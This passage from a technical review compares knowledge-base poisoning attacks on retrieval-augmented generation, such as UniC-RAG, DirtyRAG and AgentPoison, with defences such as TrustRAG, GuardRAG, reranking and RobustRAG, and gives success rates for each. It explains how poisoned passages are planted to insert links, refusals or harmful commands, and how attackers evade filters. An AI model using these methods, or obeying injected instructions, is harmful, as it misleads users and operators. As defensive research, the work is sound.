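Grouping similar questions and keeping the groups balanced in size both seem to matter. Random groups are equal in size but mix unrelated questions, and they did much worse than k-means except on HotpotQA. K-means groups similar questions, but its clusters vary widely in size. On Natural Questions, balanced clusters raised both retrieval and attack success by 12 points over k-means, with attack success rising from 70.2% to 82.2%. On HotpotQA, retrieval had almost no room to improve.

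A higher retrieval rate didn't always increase attack success by much. On Wikipedia, balanced clusters raised the retrieval rate by 11 points over k-means, but the attack success rate rose only from 66.4% to 68.2%. With 20 passages in the context, balanced clusters raised attack success by about six points.

The comparison leaves out versions of k-means that limit cluster size, which would be the closest alternatives. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN are also weak competitors because they form clusters from dense regions without a preset number of clusters, and Geng and colleagues ran them with default settings. The results are good evidence that balance helps, but not that this algorithm is the best way to achieve it.

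Greedy initialisation contributed less. With k-means on Natural Questions, it raised retrieval from 77.2% to 82.0% and attack success from 60.4% to 70.2%.

Geng and colleagues attribute UniC-RAG's lead over the first clustering attack to these two features, but some other difference between the two implementations must account for about ten points of it. UniC-RAG without either feature still reached 77.2% of Natural Questions queries, while the older attack reached only 66.8% even after they added a payload to it.

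The older attack also did much worse in this comparison than in its original tests. Without a payload, 100 of its passages reached the top 20 for 78.8% of Natural Questions queries, whereas Zhong and colleagues had reached 99.4% on unseen questions with only 50 passages, using Contriever. They used many more questions and ran the search for 5,000 steps, so the newer baseline may have had too little data or optimisation. The corpora also differ somewhat. UniC-RAG's advantage over a well-optimised version of the older attack is probably smaller than the published gap.

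### Two clusters that were too large

To show what goes wrong with k-means, Geng and colleagues examined two of its HotpotQA clusters, which each had more than 25 questions and together had 54. They planted only the two passages built for these clusters. At least one passage was among the top-k results for 53.7% of the 54 questions, and the attack succeeded on 52.1%. A single passage evidently couldn't stay close enough to so many questions.

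The comparison with the overall results is not entirely fair, because Geng and colleagues compared the 53.7% with rates from tests that used all 100 passages. With all 100 planted, k-means reached 99.8% of HotpotQA questions (499 of the 500), so passages built for other clusters must have reached nearly all the questions that these two missed. A fair test would also have planted the balanced clusters' passages a few at a time.

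This explains why large clusters do so little harm on HotpotQA, where passages are often retrieved for questions outside their own cluster. On datasets where that happens less often, each question depends more on its own passage, and balanced clusters gave a clear advantage.

### Fewer passages, but not a higher success rate

The obvious alternative is to write a passage for every question. Geng and colleagues compared UniC-RAG with PoisonedRAG and with Jamming, which puts a copy of one question before the payload. All three used the same link-insertion objective. The table gives retrieval and then attack success at top 5.

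| Dataset | UniC-RAG, 100 passages | Jamming, 100 passages | Jamming, 500 passages | PoisonedRAG, 500 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.2% / 82.2% | 19.6% / 19.6% | 97.2% / 97.2% | 60.4% / 60.0% |
| HotpotQA | 99.6% / 90.8% | 41.8% / 41.8% | 100% / 100% | 85.4% / 85.4% |
| MS MARCO | 84.4% / 73.2% | 16.2% / 16.2% | 84.0% / 84.0% | 50.4% / 50.4% |
| Wikipedia | 87.6% / 68.2% | 18.6% / 18.6% | 93.2% / 93.2% | 50.4% / 50.4% |

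Except on HotpotQA, Jamming with 100 passages covers roughly the 100 questions those passages were written for, a fifth of the total. With 500 passages, one for each question, it produces the attacker's output more often than UniC-RAG on every dataset, by 9 to 25 points. It also needs no access to the retriever. Geng and colleagues describe UniC-RAG's performance as comparable, which is fair for retrieval but not for attack success.

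Jamming's payload worked every time one of its passages was retrieved in the top 5, but UniC-RAG's sometimes failed. UniC-RAG's instruction may be less effective because it follows 50 tokens of optimised gibberish, whereas Jamming's follows a readable question. This would fit the earlier finding that longer retrieval parts can reduce attack success.

The advantage of UniC-RAG is that it needs fewer documents than an attack that plants one passage per question. In the main tests, each passage serves only five questions, so UniC-RAG needs a fifth as many. The saving grows with the number of questions, since a per-question attack on 2,000 questions would need 2,000 passages. An attacker who knows the questions and can easily plant 500 documents would do better with the simpler per-question attack.

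### Other retrievers and unseen questions

UniC-RAG also depends heavily on the retriever. On HotpotQA, its passages reached the top 5 for 99.6% of questions with Contriever and 98.2% with Contriever-MS, but only 61.4% and 64.2% with two versions of DPR. The tests included no retriever outside these two families. As with GASLITE, results from Contriever probably overstate the danger to other systems.

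UniC-RAG's success also depends on access to the retriever's weights. *DiscourseFlip* (2026), a paper on shifting opinions across a network of related questions, tested UniC-RAG in a black-box setting. The attacker built the passages using a substitute retriever and planted ten for each of 40 topics, with an average of 146 questions per topic. The passages reached the top 5 results for 10% to 12% of questions with the retriever BGE, about 2% with Qwen3-Embedding and 2% to 4% with DPR.

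These rates are much lower than the original ones, but several conditions changed at once. Each passage had to cover about 15 questions instead of five, and the goal was to change opinions instead of inserting a fixed output. PoisonedRAG did little better on average, with 1% to 14%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of losing access to the weights, but it suggests that UniC-RAG is a much weaker threat when the attacker must guess the retriever and can plant only a few documents.

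The attacker also needs to know what people will ask. In the main tests, the attacker optimises the passages on the same 500 questions used to measure success. Tran and colleagues note that the attack's effectiveness depends on how well the sampled questions and their clusters represent users' real questions. Geng and colleagues describe a harder version in which the attacker builds passages from one set of questions and uses them against another, but report no results for it.

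Transfer to unseen questions, the case that matters most in practice, is therefore unproven for UniC-RAG. Zhong's attack shows that clustered passages can transfer, at least on Contriever. But a passage fitted closely to a small cluster of five questions may be less likely to match a sixth. The closest evidence for UniC-RAG itself comes from tests with reworded versions of the original questions.

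### Reworded questions

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every question before the search. This proposed defence aims to make the question less similar to the poisoned passage. The table shows retrieval and then attack success at top 5.

| Dataset | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.2% / 82.2% | 90.0% / 76.4% |
| HotpotQA | 99.6% / 90.8% | 100% / 91.0% |
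| MS MARCO | 84.4% / 73.2% | 68.8% / 53.4% |
| Wikipedia | 87.6% / 68.2% | 87.0% / 61.4% |

Paraphrasing the questions left the attack mostly effective on three datasets, which suggests that the passages match a question's meaning and not only its exact words. On MS MARCO, attack success fell by about 20 points. Many MS MARCO questions are short search queries, so a paraphrase may change a larger share of the words. Geng and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is not a sufficient defence. They are right, since more than half of the attacks still worked even on MS MARCO, but a paraphrased question is a much easier test for the attack than a new question.

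Paraphrasing had a larger relative effect in the black-box tests in *DiscourseFlip*, cutting UniC-RAG's retrieval rate from 8.8% to 3.5%. Passages built for a different retriever probably only just reach the top 5, so a small change to the question is enough to push them out.

### Why more context can help the attacker

Retrieving more passages weakens PoisonedRAG because clean passages then outnumber the few poisoned ones, so expanding the context looks like a simple defence.

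When a system under attack by UniC-RAG retrieves more passages, the results are more likely to include the malicious passage built for the question's cluster, and may also include passages built for other clusters. All of these carry the same payload, so any of them can produce the attacker's output. When Geng and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages to 30, 40 and 50, the retrieval success rate increased on all four datasets. Attack success on HotpotQA fell slightly as the context grew but stayed above 95%.

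This result may depend on the generator. Those tests used Llama 3 8B, for which attack success on HotpotQA had already risen slightly when the number of retrieved passages increased from 5 to 20. The same increase lowered attack success from 83.8% to 76.0% with GPT-4o and from 72.8% to 54.8% with Llama 2 13B. The retrieval rate was 99.6% throughout, so the extra clean passages must have made these two models less likely to follow the malicious instruction. Retrieving more passages makes it easier for a malicious passage to be included but can still make its instruction less effective.

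Geng and colleagues also tested InstructRAG, a method that has the generator explain how the retrieved passages support an answer. UniC-RAG still made it refuse 70.4% of questions, compared with about 85% or more for the ordinary system. *DiscourseFlip* reports a more effective defense, in which a language model rewrites every retrieved passage in neutral terms. This almost completely stopped UniC-RAG because it removed the injected instruction, but it did much less against attacks that used false or one-sided evidence. An attacker can extend UniC-RAG to new questions with little effort because it relies on a single command, but that command is also an obvious thing for a defender to remove.

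### DirtyRAG: no list of questions

The DirtyRAG attack, on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR, drops UniC-RAG's two main assumptions, that the attacker has the questions and can access the models' weights. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* calls it "query-blind" and black-box. The attack generates its passages from a prompt instead of using gradients to search for tokens, so the attacker can switch payloads by changing the prompt.

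The DirtyRAG paper makes three criticisms of earlier attacks, which apply to UniC-RAG to different degrees. The first concerns the effort required. An attacker who must know the question may have to monitor conversations, write a passage and insert it before the system answers, and the operator could prevent this simply by freezing the corpus or imposing a delay. This is a strong objection to attacks that respond to a live question. It is weaker against UniC-RAG, whose attacker prepares everything in advance from a list of questions, so a freeze would help only if it came before the passages were inserted. But an attacker without a good list would still face the problem of unseen questions.

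The second criticism is that many poisoned passages read so unnaturally that a simple perplexity filter can separate them from clean text with an AUC of at least 0.9. This means the filter rates a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 90% of the time. The criticism seems to apply to UniC-RAG. *DiscourseFlip* found that UniC-RAG's passages had clearly higher perplexity than normal documents, while PoisonedRAG's largely overlapped with them. Geng and colleagues didn't test a perplexity filter as a defence.

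The third criticism is that a retrieved passage may not make the generator do what the attacker wants. UniC-RAG has this problem mainly with harmful commands, where the retrieval rate at top 5 exceeded the attack success rate by 33 to 42 percentage points. The gap was usually smaller for links and refusals.

DirtyRAG is meant to avoid all three problems and to withstand standard defences. The paper tests such attacks on its own benchmark, RAGAttack Bench, designed to correct weaknesses in earlier evaluations. A direct comparison with UniC-RAG would need the same questions, corpus and number of planted passages, because each strongly affects the success rate.

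Like DirtyRAG, the earlier black-box attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) doesn't depend on particular user questions. Both attacks suggest that researchers now want to remove the assumption that the attacker has a list of questions. UniC-RAG's clustering algorithm needs that list as input, so an attacker without one would first have to invent realistic questions. GASLITE's attacker did this with a language model for a single subject, but doing it for every subject that users might raise would be much harder.

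## Defences that detect or remove poisoned passages

A defender often can't stop strangers from adding documents, but can filter the retrieved passages before they reach the generator. Each filter checks for a particular trace of an attack, such as unnatural text, a copy of the question, or several passages that resemble one another. Most published tests of these filters use PoisonedRAG, which leaves different traces from most trigger and query-clustering attacks.

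### Unnatural text

Perplexity filters, which discard hard-to-predict text, are one of the simplest defences. They work well against the gibberish that HotFlip and similar searches produce, including Phantom's passages. They would probably catch UniC-RAG's and GASLITE's passages too, although with GASLITE a filter might have to score the optimised text separately from the readable message before it.

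AgentPoison is probably harder to catch this way, because its triggers are short and the attacker chooses them partly to fit the surrounding text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, requiring the triggers to fit barely affected the retrieval rate.

Perplexity filters do badly when a language model writes the poisoned text. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, cite results from the PoisonedRAG paper, in which the filter had an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the filter usually rated the genuine passage as more suspicious than the poisoned one, and a defender who relied on it would mainly discard good documents.

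Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found the opposite pattern for their own attack. On Natural Questions, poisoned passages had an average perplexity of 55, compared with 32 for clean ones. But the ranges overlapped so much that any threshold would miss many poisoned passages or discard many clean ones.

### Rewording the question

Some attacks depend on the exact words of a question. A defender can disrupt them by having a language model rephrase each question before the search. Rephrasing worked fairly well against AgentPoison's artificial trigger, at least on the health-records agent.

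Rephrasing the question should do much less against a natural trigger, because a reworded question about iPhones still has to mention iPhones. It is also unlikely to stop GASLITE, whose passages are often retrieved for questions the attacker has never seen. Those questions usually differ from the attacker's sample more than a paraphrase differs from its original. UniC-RAG also remained effective against paraphrasing on most datasets.

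The results for attacks on single questions are similar. Yang and colleagues found that, in a system with a reranker, rephrasing lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG only from 34.8% to 30.4%, and that of their own attack only from 72.2% to 63.8%.

### A copy of the question

PoisonedRAG's black-box version puts the user's question into the poisoned passage. Genuine documents rarely repeat a whole question, so a defender can discard any passage that contains a near copy of it. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on three open models and three datasets. With the filter in place, PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt-injection attack, all of which copy the question, each succeeded less than 12% of the time. The filter had little effect on normal accuracy.

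Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine a similar check with two others:

1. Embed the top 50 passages with a second embedding model, sort them into three groups with k-means, and keep only the largest group.
2. Discard any passage whose first 20 tokens closely match the question.
3. Have a language model answer the question from memory, then discard passages that strongly contradict its answer.

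By default, TRIS runs the third check only when the first two disagree. The table shows results for black-box PoisonedRAG with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator.

| Dataset | Attack success, undefended / TRIS | Accuracy under attack, undefended / TRIS | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% / 3% | 33% / 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% / 14% | 13% / 58% | 74% |
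| MS MARCO | 64% / 4% | 32% / 76% | 82% |

TRIS restores most of the lost accuracy but leaves a 16-point gap on HotpotQA. These figures come from systems under attack, so they don't measure how much TRIS reduces accuracy on a clean corpus.

Most of the protection comes from the second check, which alone lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4%, compared with 33% for the clustering step alone. But it is easy to get around. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the copied question, nearly all the poisoned passages still reached the top 50, and the check removed almost none. The attack then succeeded on 32% of questions with the first two checks and 15% with all three, though the third check added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

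In the same test, the clustering step was a weak filter, removing about half of the poisoned passages and about a third of the others. TRIS also needs a long list of results. When the system retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to k-means, which is unreliable on so few passages. Keeping the largest group is also a poor strategy when most of the passages are poisoned.

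A filter that flags passages containing a copied question is unlikely to catch most trigger and clustering attacks, because each poisoned passage has to match many questions and doesn't copy any one of them.

### Passages that resemble one another: TrustRAG

PoisonedRAG's attacker plants five passages that support the same false answer to the same question, so their embeddings tend to be close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to detect the poisoned passages. Its defence has two stages, each with three steps.

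The first stage removes suspicious groups:

1. Embed the retrieved passages and use k-means to split them into two groups.
2. Look for a group whose embeddings are unusually close together.
3. Compare the wording of the passages in that group using ROUGE-L. Discard the group if its passages overlap heavily, and keep it otherwise.

The second stage relies on the generator's own knowledge:

4. Have the generator write down what it knows about the question without looking at the passages.
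5. Have it combine the consistent information from this text and the remaining passages, leaving out anything that conflicts or is irrelevant.
6. Have it answer from whichever source seems more reliable, its own knowledge or the passages.

The wording check in step 3 matters because k-means always produces two groups, whether or not anything is poisoned. Suppose five embeddings lie on a line, with clean passages at 0 and 3 and poisoned ones at 9, 9.2 and 9.4. K-means puts the three poisoned passages in their own group, and TrustRAG can safely discard that group. Now suppose the clean passages are at 0, 3, 4 and 8, and the only poisoned one is at 9. K-means groups the poisoned passage with the clean one at 8. The two share little wording, so TrustRAG keeps both to avoid losing good evidence. Only the second stage can then remove the poisoned one.

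The results show the same weakness. The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Poisoned share of the results | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% (one passage) | 73% | 50% | 9% |

Clustering, the first stage, removes most of the threat when at least two poisoned passages are present, but an attack with only one still succeeds half the time. Adding the second stage lowers this to 9% on Natural Questions, 11% on MS MARCO and 18% on HotpotQA. The second stage also works against a single passage containing an injected instruction. That attack succeeds on 93% of Natural Questions queries with no defence, 52% with the first stage alone and 2% with both.

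With no attack, TrustRAG raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 71% to 82%. But these questions suit a defence that relies on the model's memory, because the model answered 70% of them correctly without retrieving anything.

### GuardRAG: groups of three or more

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same trace as TrustRAG, but without using the generator's knowledge. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and then groups the rest by repeatedly merging the closest passages until the remaining groups are farther apart than a threshold.

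GuardRAG sets a separate threshold for each question. It finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and places the threshold in the middle of the largest gap. In one example from the paper, the distances were 0.32 to 0.36 for the five poisoned passages and 0.61 to 0.95 for the other five, so the threshold was about 0.49. The poisoned passages merged into one group, and the others stayed separate. If the threshold exceeds a fixed limit, GuardRAG leaves the passages ungrouped.

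GuardRAG then scores every group of at least three passages:

S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the group, n is the number of passages in the group, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight group that closely matches the question gets a high score, and GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score.

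The table gives success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG, without and then with GuardRAG, when five of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

| Generator | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 77% / 6% | 80% / 2% | 87% / 8% |
| GPT-4o | 30% / 8% | 40% / 0% | 23% / 2% |

Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who try to keep their passages from forming one tight group. Splitting the five passages into groups of three and two barely helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time. An attacker who could see the filter's output and choose passages accordingly succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence.

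### One poisoned passage may be enough

TrustRAG's clustering and GuardRAG both look for several similar poisoned passages in one set of results, but a trigger or query-clustering attack may need only one. Phantom's attacker plants a single document, and UniC-RAG's attacker writes one passage for each group of questions. GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three passages, so it can remove a single poisoned passage only by also removing at least two clean ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when few poisoned passages are retrieved.

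The papers on TrustRAG, GuardRAG, TRIS, CamoDocs, TriShieldRAG and reranking don't report tests against Phantom, BadRAG, AgentPoison, GASLITE or UniC-RAG. The claim that such attacks would get past clustering is therefore an inference from how the filters work and from tests of other attacks that use one passage. In one such test, Jung and colleagues ran CorruptRAG against the full TrustRAG defence on HotpotQA. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with one planted document but 8.3% with ten, because the additional documents formed a tighter group.

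Clustering filters may work better against some attacks than others. AgentPoison's planted entries lie close together by design, so a filter may detect them when an agent retrieves several. A system attacked with UniC-RAG may also retrieve several passages with the same payload. Phantom and small GASLITE attacks seem more likely to escape detection.

TrustRAG's second stage might still catch a lone passage that contains a command or a false fact. It would probably have more trouble with BadRAG's one-sided articles, which contain neither.

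### When good passages look alike

Genuine documents on the same subject can also resemble one another. Jiao and colleagues tested how this affects GuardRAG by adding paraphrases of correct passages to a clean set of results. Accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and GuardRAG removed 36% of the benign passages. Near-identical copies did not have this effect because GuardRAG removes duplicates before clustering.

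TrustRAG can harm a model's answers much more when the model can't answer from memory. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about invented news events, using Llama 3.1 8B with no attack.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy with ordinary RAG | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |

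On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed almost all the evidence, and accuracy fell nearly to the level without retrieval. Accuracy stayed between 4% and 13% at every similarity threshold tested. One likely reason is that reports of the same invented event resemble one another, and the model's training data contained nothing about the event that could help correct the mistake.

This is a serious limitation because developers often use RAG for information the model doesn't have. TrustRAG's gains on Natural Questions are weak evidence of how it would perform on such information. The dataset is an extreme case, though, and ordinary RAG answered fewer than a third of its questions correctly.

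TRIS's third check seems to handle missing knowledge more safely because it keeps a passage when the model is unsure. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training cutoff, it kept all 50 clean passages. However, the check gives no protection when the model is unsure, so TRIS has to rely on its other checks.

### Reranking

A reranker scores the retriever's candidates again before the system chooses which to give the generator. It processes the question and a passage together, whereas the retriever embeds them separately. This takes too long for a whole corpus but is practical for the top 100 results. A reranker can give a low score to a passage that is incoherent or doesn't really answer the question, even if the passage's embedding is very close to the question's.

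Yang and colleagues trained two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on ordinary questions and documents with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, so that an attacker gained no advantage from copying the question into a planted passage. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, five planted passages per question and five passages in the final context.

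| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

Without an attack, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM and 41.4% with ELECTRA, so the protection cost nothing in normal accuracy.

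Jung and colleagues got much worse results with their reranker. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 62% to 69% of the time across three datasets and three open models. They explain that copying the question into a passage makes the reranker score it as more relevant. Adding the question to every passage probably accounts for much of the difference between the two papers, although they also planted ten passages per question instead of five. A standard reranker therefore can't be relied on to block PoisonedRAG.

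Even the better setup often fails against an attack designed for it. Without access to any of the system's models, Yang and colleagues wrote passages to suit a reranker's preferences and succeeded on 63.0% of Natural Questions queries with MiniLM. Access to the reranker's weights raised this to 72.2%. The version with access to the weights still succeeded on 58.6% with only one planted passage per question.

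Adding TrustRAG reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 72.2% to 48.0% but made the system about five times slower. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, it made the system only about two times slower, so the slowdown evidently depends on the setup.

Reranking judges each passage separately, so unlike clustering, it can reject a lone poisoned passage without comparing it with others. Phantom's gibberish and UniC-RAG's inserted commands might rank badly for the same reasons that prompt injection did, but Yang and colleagues tested only attacks on known questions. BadRAG's passages might rank higher because they are mostly genuine prose about the subject.

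### Averages across seven defences

Jung and colleagues designed the CamoDocs attack to show how much existing filters miss. They tested it against seven defences, including TrustRAG, reranking, the filter for copied questions and a language model that screens each passage. The table gives the attack's average success rate across the seven defences, as a range over three open generators.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
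|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44–46% | 61–63% |
| Natural Questions | 42–46% | 32–35% |
| MS MARCO | 43–45% | 25–26% |

CamoDocs is stronger only on HotpotQA. The paper's tests on newer commercial models also used HotpotQA, with averages of 61.8% on GPT-5.4 mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack would probably look weaker on other datasets.

Averages are also a poor guide for a defender, who can choose the most effective filter. In these tests, the filter for copied questions held PoisonedRAG to 7–12%. TrustRAG was the best of the seven defences against CamoDocs, limiting it to 9–29% on the open models, but it also removed most of the useful evidence on NeoQA.

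### Layers that fail together

One defence is to combine several filters, so that a passage has to get past all of them. TriShieldRAG has three layers. The first screens individual documents for repetitive text, stock phrases and copied questions. The second ranks the retrieved passages by source, relevance and the words they share with other results. In the third, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer the question, and the system accepts an answer if at least two agree.

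Mohanty and colleagues tested TriShieldRAG first against the original PoisonedRAG documents, then against an attacker who changed only the documents' formatting, not their false claims. The table shows attack success rates without and then with TriShieldRAG.

| Dataset | Original documents | Reformatted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% / 1% | 56% / 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% / 10% | 86% / 85% |

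The excellent results in the first column come almost entirely from the first layer's check for a copied question. After reformatting, all 500 documents for each dataset passed that layer. The other two layers gave no protection, and on Natural Questions the defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one.

The second layer can make things worse because part of it rewards passages that share words with the rest of the results, a similarity that TrustRAG and GuardRAG treat as suspicious. Poisoned passages for the same question share many words, so once there are enough of them, they score higher than the clean ones. This happened when they made up about 21% of the results on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

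The tests also gave the second layer an unrealistic advantage by labelling the planted documents as untrusted. A real attacker would avoid that label if possible, so the layer might do even worse in practice.

Mohanty and colleagues measured the last two layers directly by putting between zero and five reformatted passages into a set of five results. With no poisoned passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 2% of questions. This rose to 13% with one passage, 42% with two and 99% with five. The increase from 2% to 13% suggests that a single passage can get through all three layers, though less often than a group can.

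Agreement among the models was a poor sign that an answer was correct. It averaged 94% with no poisoned passages and 96% when all five were poisoned. The models come from different companies, but they all read the same passages and so tend to make the same mistake. Even without an attack, the third layer discarded a clean passage on 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded correct answers differently. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from each passage separately and then combining the answers, as certified aggregation does, provides more independence than showing the same passages to several models.

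## Defences that limit the influence of any one passage, and tracing after an attack

A system can tolerate some poisoned passages by limiting how much each retrieved passage can change the answer. Unlike filtering, this approach does not require recognising the poisoned passages, which is hard when they read like ordinary evidence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such defence, RobustRAG, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

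### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG has the generator answer the question separately from each retrieved passage, then combines the answers. If one of ten passages is poisoned, it can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. This doesn't work for free text, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore offer two other methods. In the first, the system collects the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and asks the generator to answer again using only the common ones. In the second, it builds one answer token by token. At each step, it adds up the probabilities the generator gives each possible next token after reading each passage, and picks the token with the highest total. A passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

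With its default settings for short answers, RobustRAG's keyword method keeps a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so one poisoned passage can't introduce a new one. But RobustRAG discards "I don't know" answers. If only five passages produce an answer, a keyword needs to appear in only one, so a single poisoned passage can introduce it.

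### A certificate for ten passages

A certificate is a proof that no poisoned text can make the system answer a particular question wrongly, as long as the attacker controls at most k′ of the k retrieved passages. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can choose where the poisoned passages rank. They push out the lowest-ranked clean passages, so the k − k′ highest-ranked clean ones remain. For a majority vote, the correct answer must lead among these, and

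votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and a clean system retrieves ten passages. In rank order, they support A, A, B, A, A, A, C, A, B and A.

| Poisoned passages | Clean votes left | Lead | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 6, B 2, C 1 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | A 6, B 1, C 1 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | A 5, B 1, C 1 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | A 5, B 1 | 4 | no |
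| 5 | A 4, B 1 | 3 | no |

With four poisoned passages, the attacker can give all four votes to B and force a tie. An attacker who wanted a new answer, D, would still lose by five votes to four and would need a fifth poisoned passage to win, so the lack of a certificate doesn't mean that every attack succeeds.

Real questions often have less support than this, as Zhang and colleagues found on Natural Questions. If only two clean passages produce an answer and both are right, the correct answer leads by two, which is enough to withstand one poisoned passage but not two.

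Calculating a certificate also requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so developers can use certificates to evaluate a system on test questions but can't certify its answer to a new question.

### Accuracy and cost

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions per dataset, using ten results from Google Search. The table shows accuracy with Llama 2 7B. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly even if one of the ten passages is poisoned. RealtimeQA is a dataset of questions about the news.

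| Task and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |

RobustRAG loses little accuracy on clean data, but its guarantee covers only about half to two-thirds of the short-answer questions that it normally gets right. It did better against actual attacks. With the keyword method, the same model answered 64% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under both prompt injection and PoisonedRAG, and the attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time. Certified accuracy is lower because it allows for the worst possible text, and it fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned.

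The system makes ten model calls for a vote and eleven for the keyword method, compared with one for ordinary RAG. Each call is short, and Xiang and colleagues measured response times only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as normal, using Mistral 7B on one GPU. A later test with DeepSeek found a much larger slowdown, from 2 seconds to 21 seconds with ten documents and to 94 seconds with fifty. The rate of about two seconds per document suggests that the calls ran one after another.

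Answering from separate passages might also fail when a question requires facts from several of them. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work. In a later comparison on HotpotQA without an attack, RobustRAG scored two points above ordinary RAG with Mistral 7B but eleven points below it with Vicuna 7B, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

### When every retrieved passage is poisoned

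Chen and colleagues argue in the AgentPoison paper that isolation can hardly stop their attack, because they can ensure that every retrieved entry is poisoned. The ten-passage example supports their reasoning. If all ten passages are poisoned, there are no clean votes and the system gives the attacker's answer. The certificate does not cover this case because it requires a clean majority.

But the objection depends on how many entries the agent retrieves. The attack on the health-records agent planted only two entries and nearly always met the standard that every retrieved entry be poisoned, so that agent can't have retrieved more than two. If it had retrieved ten, at least eight would have been clean. In the example, two poisoned votes can't change the result, and even four can't make a new answer win.

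Retrieving more entries may help less than this suggests. AgentPoison's trigger moves the query away from the ordinary contents of the memory, so the clean entries retrieved alongside the poisoned ones may have little to do with the task and may not agree on the right action. This objection is untested, because Chen and colleagues didn't try the attack against isolation.

Isolation is also harder to apply to some agents. The driving agent, for example, uses a language model to choose the single most relevant experience from those it retrieves, so one entry has all the influence.

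### One poisoned passage or several

Isolation works best when an attack puts only one poisoned passage in the results. Most attack papers report how often at least one poisoned passage was retrieved, but not how many were retrieved, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from the number planted.

| Attack | Planted in the main tests | Likely number in one set of results |
|---|---|---|
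| Phantom | 1 document | one |
| MemPoison | 1 memory entry | one |
| PR-Attack | 1 per target question | one |
| BadRAG | 10 in total | one or several |
| GASLITE | 10 per subject | one or several |
| UniC-RAG | 1 per cluster, 100 in total | one or several |
| AIP | 5 per template | several |
| TrojanRAG | 5 per sampled question | several, possibly all |
| AgentPoison | 2 to 20 entries | all |

Phantom seems especially ill-suited to getting past RobustRAG. Its refusal payload makes the generator say it doesn't know, and RobustRAG discards such answers before counting. Its payload for leaking retrieved passages would also leak little, because the generator receives the poisoned passage without the others. A command to use a tool could still do harm if the system lets the generator use tools while answering from individual passages, because the tool would run before any vote.

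UniC-RAG is harder to contain. If two of its passages reach the top ten, their shared link or command can pass the keyword threshold.

### PRA-RAG: a guarantee about embeddings

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, try to avoid the cost of many model calls by combining the passages before the generator answers:

1. Retrieve eight passages and form every possible subset of three, which gives 56 subsets.
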